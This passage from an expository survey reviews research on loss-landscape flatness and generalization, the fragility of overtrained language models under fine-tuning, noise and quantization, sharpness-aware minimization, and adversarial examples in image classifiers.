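The top eigenvalue of a finished network may therefore reflect little more than the learning rate its developers chose. The exact limit of 2/η applies to training on the full data set. With small random batches, the curvature doesn't level off at a fixed value, although learning rate and batch size still affect it strongly. Comparing networks trained with different learning rates cannot separate the effect of flatness from other effects of the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that curvature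 is connected to generalization.

### Three ways to reach the same pretraining loss

Language models see so much text in pretraining that their training loss and expected loss are usually close. Liu and colleagues, at Stanford, therefore asked a different question from Keskar and colleagues, which was whether flatter models transfer better to new tasks when all the models compared have reached almost the lowest possible expected loss.

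The models learned to fill in masked words in text from three artificial sources: a random grammar, a chain of hidden states that emits words, and a small language model called OPT. Models pretrained on the grammar's text then had to identify the grammatical category of part of a sentence. In most tests, the pretrained network stayed fixed and only a linear classifier was trained on its representations, so the results depend on what such a classifier could extract from them.

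They varied three things while the pretraining loss stayed nearly constant:

- They continued training after the loss had stopped falling. On the grammar and hidden-state data, the trace of the Hessian went down and accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6 and 4.0 points.
- They used larger models. On the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as model size increased, and accuracy on one task rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent.
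- They changed the training algorithm. An adversarial version kept the pretraining loss low while it deliberately made the representations worse for the later tasks. At a loss of 3.20, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 per cent on one task, compared with 19.3 and 50.2 per cent for the adversarial one.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers treated each small model as a large one with copied weights, which computes the same function. Without this step, the models' Hessians would have different dimensions.

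The losses are not perfectly equal. In a more precise comparison, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.204 and the adversarial one 3.206, with a minimum of 3.196, so the adversarial model was about a quarter farther above the minimum. This difference is unlikely to explain the adversarial model's worse task performance, because even the lowest possible loss did not give the best score. The researchers tested this by using the true word probabilities as a representation, as if a model had stored a perfect look-up table. It scored 71.2 per cent on one task, where the ordinary model scored 89.9 and the adversarial one 83.1. Ordinary training had therefore produced representations that were more useful than the true probabilities. This goes beyond the guarantee of Saunshi and colleagues, which rests on how well a simple classifier can do with those probabilities.

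The evidence that the models transfer differently is stronger than the evidence linking those differences to flatness. The adversarial method directly trains the model to transfer poorly, and the higher curvature could be a side effect. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides the trace. Continued training is the cleanest of the three comparisons, but its gains were small. All the text was artificial, and for the grammar and the hidden-state chain, the later tasks used the same distribution as pretraining.

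### Why gradient noise favours flat solutions

Liu and colleagues also proved that SGD moves towards flatter solutions after the loss has reached its minimum. Training on text never becomes completely still, because even a perfect model cannot predict every word, and each batch therefore pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. At a minimum, the covariance of these pushes equals the Hessian, so the weights shake most in the steepest directions. This shaking produces a slow drift along the set of solutions. For very small learning rates η and batches of B examples, the drift follows

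dθ/dt = −(1/4B) ∇ tr H(θ)

where the gradient runs only along the set of minima and one unit of time t takes 1/η² steps. SGD therefore behaves as if it were minimising the trace while it keeps the loss at its lowest value.

The two-weight network is a simple example. Suppose the target is 1 plus random noise of variance 1, and let r be the network's error on one noisy example. An SGD step changes w₁ to w₁ − ηrw₂ and w₂ to w₂ − ηrw₁, which multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²r². The noise keeps r from settling at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking and the weights drift from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), where the trace is lowest. With a learning rate of 0.001, the difference takes roughly 700,000 steps to halve.

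Apart from small fluctuations, the network's function stays the same throughout this drift. Flattening can therefore be just a rebalancing of the weights that doesn't improve transfer. It helps transfer only if the flatter solutions also contain more useful representations.

Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to a new task in one special case, a one-layer transformer that must fill in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets. The network can solve this with two neurons that count the surplus of one kind of bracket, or with many random neurons whose outputs add up to the right answer. Only one of the two counting neurons is active at a time, so their outputs don't cancel. The random neurons' outputs often do, as in 101 − 100 = 1, and small changes to large opposing terms have large effects. Counting is therefore the flatter solution.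 After n examples, a classifier built on the flattest solution learns to count brackets in arbitrary strings without error with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9 per cent for ten examples.

The theorem about drift assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface, that training starts on this surface, and that the learning rate is tiny. It covers SGD, but the researchers trained most of their models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They used SGD for the comparison of models at different stages of training.

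### A wide test of adaptive sharpness

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in modern networks. They looked for a strong pattern, in which sharpness and test error rise together, and a weaker one, in which at least the flattest models generalize well.

| Networks | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Correlation with test error near zero or negative |
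| 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on three sets of unfamiliar images |
| 50 of the BERT classifiers from McCoy and colleagues | Correlation of at most 0.04 on MNLI and HANS |
| 200 small image networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 | Strong correlation only among networks trained with the same data augmentation |
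| 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | No strong positive correlation, and −0.68 for one measure |

They found no support for either pattern in any of these sets. The learning rate may explain the CLIP result. Higher learning rates produced flatter solutions but also changed more of the pretrained features, which had made the original model reliable on unfamiliar images.

The BERT classifiers come closest to a comparison at equal loss, since they had nearly equal accuracy on MNLI. On one part of HANS their error ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, and sharpness barely predicted which ones would fail. Juneja and colleagues had already found this for the same classifiers with their own measure of sharpness.

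Andriushchenko and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a general rule that flatter networks are better, but weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared pretrained models near the lowest possible loss and tested how useful their representations were for new tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the errors of finished classifiers, most of which had unequal losses. They also measured sharpness by the worst-case rise in loss, while Liu and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian.

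### Flatness in fine-tuned language models

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the AI infrastructure company Baseten, tested more recent language models in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four data sets from customers, on topics such as leasing and technical support. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network. Within each combination of model, data set and method, they varied only the learning rate and batch size.

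For each of 224 runs, the researchers measured the loss on 200 held-out examples, had GPT-5.5 grade the model's answers to them, and estimated the Fisher trace from 64 sampled tokens. They left out four runs whose models produced endless output. They had decided in advance to reject the flatness hypothesis if the trace added no information about answer quality among runs with equal loss.

Lower loss went with better answers in all four combinations of model and method, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace was a weaker predictor in every combination. For Llama with all weights trained, its correlation had the opposite sign, so sharper models did better. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the trace adds no reliable ranking at matched loss. The trace did fall as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as the theory of gradient noise predicts.

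The null result is weaker among runs with nearly equal loss. In pairs whose losses differed by less than 0.01 nats, the flatter run had the better score 57 to 77 per cent of the time. The highest figure, 17 out of 22 pairs, would be unlikely by chance if it were the only result (p ≈ 0.008), but it is the best of several.

O'Neill and colleagues also point out that a sweep of learning rates from one base model doesn't test Liu and colleagues' claim, which was about transfer to other tasks, because the sweep graded models on the task they had just trained on. A closer test uses IFEval, a benchmark of general instruction-following, an ability that usually declines when a model trains on a narrow task. Across eight models, one for each combination of two optimisers and four data sets, the rank correlation with IFEval score was −0.71 for trace and −0.36 for loss, so flatter models tended to keep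 more of their general ability. With only eight models and two optimisers, however, flatness may only have reflected which optimiser was used.

Their measurements of nine base models show that such a correlation can mislead. The trace per weight had a correlation of −0.90 with answer quality, compared with −0.35 for loss. But larger models had lower traces and better answers, and correcting for size weakened the correlation to about −0.15. The same caution applies to the comparison of model sizes by Liu and colleagues.

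### Optimisers as a source of different solutions

In that comparison, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, and chose the best learning rate for each. AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives its update equal strength in all the directions it covers. Muon's loss was lower by at most 0.012 nats, and the two were about equal on the trained tasks. But Muon's trace was lower by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and its IFEval scores were higher on all four data sets, by 0.09 on average. The choice of optimiser seems to have affected how much general ability the model kept, whether or not flatness was the reason.

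In the position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that such effects deserve much more attention. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the optimiser influences which one training reaches. Researchers usually judge an optimiser by how fast it lowers the loss, which does not capture this influence.

Their main example is how networks forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. They trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. Shampoo accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three optimisers started from the same weights, and training on each task stopped when test error was lowest. At the end, the Shampoo networks had the best average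 accuracy over the three tasks. Their representations also occupied fewer dimensions, which fits the proposed explanation that each task used less of the network and left more room for the next.

In another test, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, a close relative of AdamW, it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The networks were tiny and were not compared at equal loss, so the results illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

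The other example concerns sparse solutions, which have many weights near zero that one can delete with little harm. Pascanu and colleagues propose multiplying the update to each weight w by |w|^β, so that small weights hardly move. The duplicate-feature network shows the effect at exactly equal loss. The table gives the result of training from the weights 0.1 and 0.2 with very small steps:

| β | Final weights | Loss where x₁ = x₂ | Output at (1, −1) |
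|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary gradient descent) | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.16 and 0.84 | 0 | −0.68 |

As β rises, the network relies more on one feature and less on the other. The Hessian is the same in all three cases, so measuring the loss and its unadjusted curvature would not show which optimiser produced a given network.

Pascanu and colleagues accept the objection that rewriting the model's weights in different coordinates and keeping the usual optimiser could have the same effect. The sparse example began as such a rewriting. However, developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually cannot change its design but can still choose the optimiser.

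## Overtrained language models that are easily damaged by changes to their weights

Fine-tuning a language model or rounding its weights can damage abilities the model already had, and pretraining loss does not measure the extent of this damage. In several experiments, longer pretraining lowered the loss but made the model easier to damage.

### Better base models that fine-tune worse

OLMo-1B is an open language model with about a billion weights, and its developers published copies saved at intervals during pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six of these copies to follow instructions, using the Anthropic-HH collection of conversations. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterwards. It scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval,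 which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model, and 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores after fine-tuning matched those of a copy with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases where, beyond some amount of pretraining, further pretraining makes a model perform worse after its weights are later changed. They tried seven learning rates for each saved copy of the model and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain the drop. But the drop is small, and the evidence for it comes from one copy, saved after 2.3 trillion tokens of a single pretraining run. The drop also depended on the task. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its image scores kept rising with longer pretraining,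 while its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell.

An OLMo model with 7 billion weights showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still become overtrained with more tokens, because 3 trillion is only about 430 per weight for this model, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train small models on far more because small models are cheap to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight.

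### Gaussian noise and a U-shaped curve

Later public checkpoints of OLMo-1B had not only trained for longer but also had lower learning rates, because the developers lowered the rate over the course of pretraining. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

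They then made the simplest possible change to the finished weights θ, which was to add random noise:

θ̃ = θ + ε

They drew each entry of ε from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was γ times that of the layer's initial weights. Layers with larger initial weights therefore received more noise, but the amount each layer received did not depend on how long the model had trained.

For a fixed noise level γ, the rise in perplexity caused by the noise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, while the perplexity of the unaltered model fell steadily. Early in training, the unaltered model's perplexity fell faster than the damage from noise grew, so longer training improved the noisy model. Later the damage grew faster, and longer training made the noisy model worse. The noisy model's perplexity therefore follows a U-shape when plotted against training length, and it starts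 rising earlier in training when more noise is added.

Springer and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. The product of the two matrices has to match a target matrix, which consists of independent components of different strengths. Starting from small weights, training learns the components in order from strongest to weakest. Learning a component of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². It also adds 2dγ²σ to the average damage from noise, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the standard deviation of the noise, because larger weights in one matrix amplify the noise in the other. Learning the component therefore helps the noisy network only if σ is greater than 2dγ².

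The table gives an example with components of strength 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and with 2dγ² = 1.5. It leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Components learned | Loss without noise | Damage from noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 0 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 6 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 9 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 10.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The ordinary loss falls to zero, but the noisy network performs best after two components. Doubling the noise variance moves this best point back to one component.

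Fine-tuning the small language models gave similar results. At a fixed learning rate, the models with the longest pretraining lost the most of their ability to predict web text, even though their weights moved no farther than those of the other models. The distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining.

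Choosing the best learning rate for fine-tuning each model only partly prevented the damage. On four of the six tasks shown, long pretraining still eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of web text, and on two it worsened performance on the new task. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can prevent the model from learning the task.

### Distance and directional curvature

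A standard approximation explains how a model can lose more without moving farther. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply it to any later change Δ in the weights, whether it comes from fine-tuning, rounding or noise:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here L is the pretraining loss and H its Hessian. Long pretraining leaves the slope ∇L small, so the last term accounts for most of the rise in loss. Writing ‖Δ‖ for the length of the change gives

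damage ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

The directional curvature κ is how sharply the loss curves upwards along the direction of the change. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in a perpendicular direction. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second. A move of the same length diagonally between them has a curvature of 50.5 and raises the loss by about 0.25. Doubling the length of any move quadruples the rise in loss. Random noise with standard deviation λ in every weight raises the loss by ½λ² times the trace of H on average.

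Although the rescaling objection weakens curvature as an explanation of generalization, it has less force when curvature is used to predict damage from weight changes. The two-weight networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their difference in curvature matters if the weights change by a fixed amount. The difference disappears if each weight changes in proportion to its size. Predicting damage therefore requires both the curvature and the actual change in the weights.

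### Rounding and the learning rate

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits, is a practical version of the noise test. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Quantization programs usually use a separate scale for each small group of weights, and the better ones are also designed to keep each layer's output on sample text nearly unchanged.

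Two 2024 studies, by Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al., concluded that rounding a model's weights does more damage if the model was trained on more data. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the learning rate, rather than the amount of data, explains this effect. They rounded the weights of hundreds of saved copies of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and measured the percentage rise in loss.

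One clear example is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Its developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. The damage from rounding its weights rose quickly at the start of training, stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate began to fall. Before the jump, SmolLM3 had been trained on about 3,300 tokens per weight, more than OLMo-1B had by the end of its training.

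Published models cannot isolate the effect of lowering the learning rate, because developers sometimes change other things when they lower it. For instance, the developers of OLMo 2 switched to higher-quality text when they began the final steep reduction. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained models with 160 million weights on one kind of text and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of training, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. Rounding the final weights did similar damage to all the models.

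They also repeated an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with two learning rate schedules. Under the original cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout the run, the damage grew with the number of tokens. When the rate was held constant and then lowered over a short period, the damage grew more slowly in models with 70 million weights and did not grow in models with 160 million.

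In another of their experiments, models trained with peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar validation loss, but rounding the weights to 3 or 4 bits damaged the model with the higher rate less, even though it moved that model's weights farther. The loss surface around those weights was flatter, and in the damage estimate this lower curvature outweighed the greater distance.

The other experiment used a constant learning rate and averaged the weights of the last five saved copies. At full precision, the averaged model had a higher loss than models whose learning rate was lowered during training. After rounding to 3 bits, it had a lower loss than any of them. Anyone who planned to round the model would therefore have chosen the wrong one by comparing full-precision loss.

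The level of the learning rate only partly explains the damage. One model trained on a cosine schedule with a high peak rate had lower loss and less rounding damage than models trained with a lower constant rate and a final decline. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both rose as the learning rate fell. They propose, without claiming proof, that a falling rate lets the model enter sharper regions of the loss landscape, which fits the known limit that step size places on curvature.

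This explanation doesn't fully account for the U-shape in the noise experiment, because Springer and colleagues trained all their models with the same peak learning rate and decayed it to zero. But they used a cosine schedule, which keeps the rate below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last 18 per cent of the run, or about 0.7 billion tokens in their shortest run and 24 billion in their longest. The long runs may have made models fragile because they included more training at low learning rates, rather than because they used more tokens overall. Repeating the noise experiment with a final decay of the same length in every run would separate these two possible causes.

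Liu and colleagues found earlier that continued pretraining made models flatter and more useful for later tasks, which seems to conflict with the finding that overtraining makes models easier to damage. Springer and colleagues point out that the models in the earlier study had already reached almost the lowest possible loss, which rarely happens in pretraining on web text.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

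Fine-tuning, like rounding, changes a model's weights. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether a falling learning rate also makes models forget more during fine-tuning. Computing the curvature of a large model takes a lot of computation, so they estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. The sharpness of SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-weight model Apertus changed little while the learning rate was constant, then increased greatly when it fell.

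Rofin and colleagues next fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3 from different stages of pretraining, using the same learning rate and number of steps for each. Fine-tuning damaged general ability much more in copies saved after the pretraining learning rate began to fall. It also changed those copies' internal representations much more, while the amount of change was nearly the same across all the earlier copies. Rofin and colleagues find this evidence convincing but concede that it is correlational.

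The learning rate used in fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each at several rates and compared them when they had reached the same training loss on the new task. Despite the equal loss, models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their representations had turned farther from those of the base model.

They trace this to the effect of a single step. The representation turns roughly in proportion to the step size, but the loss falls less than proportionally. Suppose a small step turns the representation by 1 degree and lowers the loss by 1 unit, while a step twice as large turns it by 2 degrees and lowers the loss by 1.5 units. Lowering the loss by 3 units then takes either three small steps, which turn the representation by 3 degrees in total, or two large steps, which turn it by 4. Starting from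 a sharper base model had much the same effect as using larger steps.

### A gradual change of task

The path that fine-tuning takes also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning switches at once from general text to a narrow set of examples. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace the switch with a gradual transition. At step k of fine-tuning, the model minimises

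(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss, with α = min(k/τ, 1)

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over the first τ steps, after which training continues on the new task alone. If τ is 1,000, the two losses count equally at step 500.

They tested this method on copies of OLMo-1B with different amounts of pretraining. Under ordinary fine-tuning, performance declined with longer pretraining, as Springer and colleagues had found. With the gradual transition, performance held steady or improved, and the copy with the most pretraining had the best result on one of the two instruction sets. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also helped.

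These results weaken the practical case against long pretraining, but they don't show that the late copies were hard to damage. A late copy may still be more sensitive to noise in most directions, while the pretraining text keeps fine-tuning away from the most harmful ones. Both remedies also require pretraining data, which people who download an open model often lack.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

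Instead of changing the fine-tuning, Watts and colleagues changed the pretraining so that the base model would be harder to damage. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over θ: the largest L(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

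1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this higher point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

In the two-weight network, ordinary gradient descent with very small steps leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so a network at (10, 0.1) stays there. Near the minimum, each SAM step multiplies this difference by about 1 − 2ηρ², where η is the learning rate, which slowly moves the weights towards the flatter solution (1, 1). The function the network computes hardly changes, but noise of a fixed size in the weights does less and less damage.

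Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either the usual optimiser, AdamW, or AdamW with SAM. They tuned the learning rates for AdamW and reused them for SAM, which favours AdamW. They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and measured the loss of each resulting model on the new task and on pretraining text. A model that barely changes during fine-tuning forgets little but also learns little, so they compared forgetting at equal loss on the new task.

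The main result comes from models with 60 million weights that were pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. Fine-tuning raised pretraining loss by about 0.5 nats for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, an increase 80 per cent smaller. Perplexity rose by 65 per cent and 11 per cent respectively. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models' loss was similar to that of the AdamW models or slightly worse. SAM helped least when the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because those examples are the most similar to the pretraining text.

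Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM models forget less only because SAM trains more slowly, which would make them resemble AdamW models stopped early, before they become fragile. They compared SAM and AdamW models that had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. For each model, they found the least forgetting among all the fine-tuning runs that reached a set loss on the new task. The SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five tasks, AdamW models began to forget more as their base loss fell to around 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the same range. Slower training therefore cannot explain why these models differ in robustness at equal pretraining loss.

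SAM also reduced the damage from Gaussian noise and rounding to 4 bits. In the models trained longest, rounding raised the loss only a third to a half as much with SAM as with AdamW.

Changing only AdamW's learning rate had similar benefits, which supports the learning-rate explanation with experimental evidence that the SmolLM3 results did not provide. Higher peak rates reduced both forgetting and rounding damage, even at ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. A shorter final decline in the learning rate also helped. Pretraining loss was lowest when the decline took 20 per cent of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5 per cent, the shortest period tried.

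These results also make the evidence about training length harder to interpret. For the models with 60 million weights, the peak learning rate that Watts and colleagues used fell from 0.001 in the shortest runs to 0.0003 in the longest, because longer runs reach a lower loss with lower rates. Some of the growing fragility of their AdamW models may therefore come from the lower rates.

### A test at one billion weights

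SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues found that using it only while the learning rate falls keeps much of the benefit with about 10 per cent more computation. They tried this on OLMo-2-1B, a newer model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained one version with the standard optimiser and another with SAM, each for 50 billion more tokens. The two versions' average scores on ten benchmarks were almost equal, at 43.2 and 42.9.

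After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31 per cent less of its benchmark performance. It lost 22 per cent less after fine-tuning on a second mathematics collection and 35 per cent less after fine-tuning on instruction-following data. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile, a collection of texts about music, but in their results section they report an improvement on all four data sets. They do not know which features of the new data determine whether flatness helps.

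Rounding to 4 bits cost the SAM version 40 per cent less performance, but most of that advantage comes from one benchmark, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Version | All ten benchmarks | GSM8K | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Standard, 4-bit | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| SAM, 4-bit | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

SAM reduces the damage by 40 per cent when GSM8K is included, but by only 17 per cent without it. Solving a mathematics problem takes a long chain of correct tokens, so small errors may accumulate more than they do in multiple-choice questions. The difference on GSM8K would matter to users, but it is weak evidence that SAM protects every ability equally. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one such training run per optimiser.

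### Checking the damage estimate

Watts and colleagues designed their methods around curvature, so they checked whether curvature accounts for the results. In 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, they measured the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each model's weights. Curvature rose with longer pretraining, but it was lower and rose more slowly in SAM models. Higher peak learning rates also lowered it.

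They then compared the estimated damage with the damage they observed. The estimate was close for models with short pretraining and for low fine-tuning rates. In other cases it was usually too high, so it worked as a rough upper limit. Watts and colleagues conclude that lower curvature explains why their models forget less. But the estimate was least accurate after long pretraining, which is also where SAM helped most, and lowering a loose upper limit does not guarantee that the actual damage falls.

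Springer and colleagues found the opposite error. The real loss rose well above the estimate when they added strong noise to their models, or moved one towards the weights it had after fine-tuning on a news-classification task. The two teams used different models, training text and fine-tuning tasks, and the curvature at one point does not determine how the loss behaves far away. For example, 1 − cos x and eˣ − x − 1 both have a minimum at x = 0 and a curvature of 1 there, so the estimate for each is ½x². At x = 2 the estimate is 2, but the true values are about 1.4 and 4.4.

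## Image classifiers that are accurate but fail on slightly altered images

Small changes to a network's inputs can reduce its accuracy as much as changes to its weights can. An ordinary image classifier may correctly label 95 per cent of the photographs in a test set, then mislabel all of them after an attacker shifts their colour values by amounts too small for people to notice. These altered images, called adversarial examples, almost never occur in held-out data, so the expected loss does not reflect the problem.

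### Average loss and worst-case loss

Expected loss is the average of L(x, y), the loss on an image x with correct label y. Worst-case loss is the average of the highest loss that an attacker could reach near each image:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of [largest L(x + δ, y) with every entry of δ between −ε and ε]

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual limit ε for these images is 8/255, or about 0.031.

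A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A picture of a cat has a score of 0.9. An attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by

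3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96

The score falls to −0.06, which changes the answer, and the cross-entropy on this image rises from 0.34 to 0.73 nats. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02. So testing with random changes of this size would almost never find the error.

### Adversarial training

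In a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst possible change. For a neural network, an attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how the loss responds to each colour value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves back any value that is more than ε from its original.

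Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to have a low worst-case loss by repeating two steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to raise the loss on each image in the batch as far as the limit allows.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

A classical theorem implies that the second step reduces the worst-case loss if the first step finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

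On CIFAR-10, the network had an accuracy of 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it had these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained network of similar design was 94.78 per cent accurate on unaltered images and 0 per cent accurate under attack. Adversarial training therefore greatly improved accuracy under attack, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 points. It also required a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

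### Useful features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this failure to the features that classifiers learn. A feature is any number computed from an image, shifted so that its mean is zero. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over images x. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robustly useful.

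They tested this idea with images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Train a new network on a full set of such images, then test it on real, unaltered images with their true labels.

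In one version, the new class was chosen at random for each image. In the other, it depended on the old class, so every image of a dog might be assigned the class "cat". The table also gives results for a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images (%) | On real ImageNet images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
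| Altered, fixed new class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed version is the stronger evidence, despite its lower scores. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random version could come from traces of robust features. In the fixed version, a network that relied on the visible dog would call real dogs cats, so robust features would lower its score. Its 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 per cent, must come from patterns that people don't notice but that also occur in real photographs.

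Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they built the set from an ordinary network's features instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

A low loss therefore shows that a network has found patterns that predict the labels, including patterns that a tiny change to the image can reverse. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that these patterns are useful predictors, not products of overfitting. Held-out images contain them too, so held-out loss cannot reveal a network's reliance on them. The ink marks around skin lesions, described earlier, create the same problem.

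This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but not others, and networks trained on them do not learn to classify real images well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but argue that non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages relying on them.

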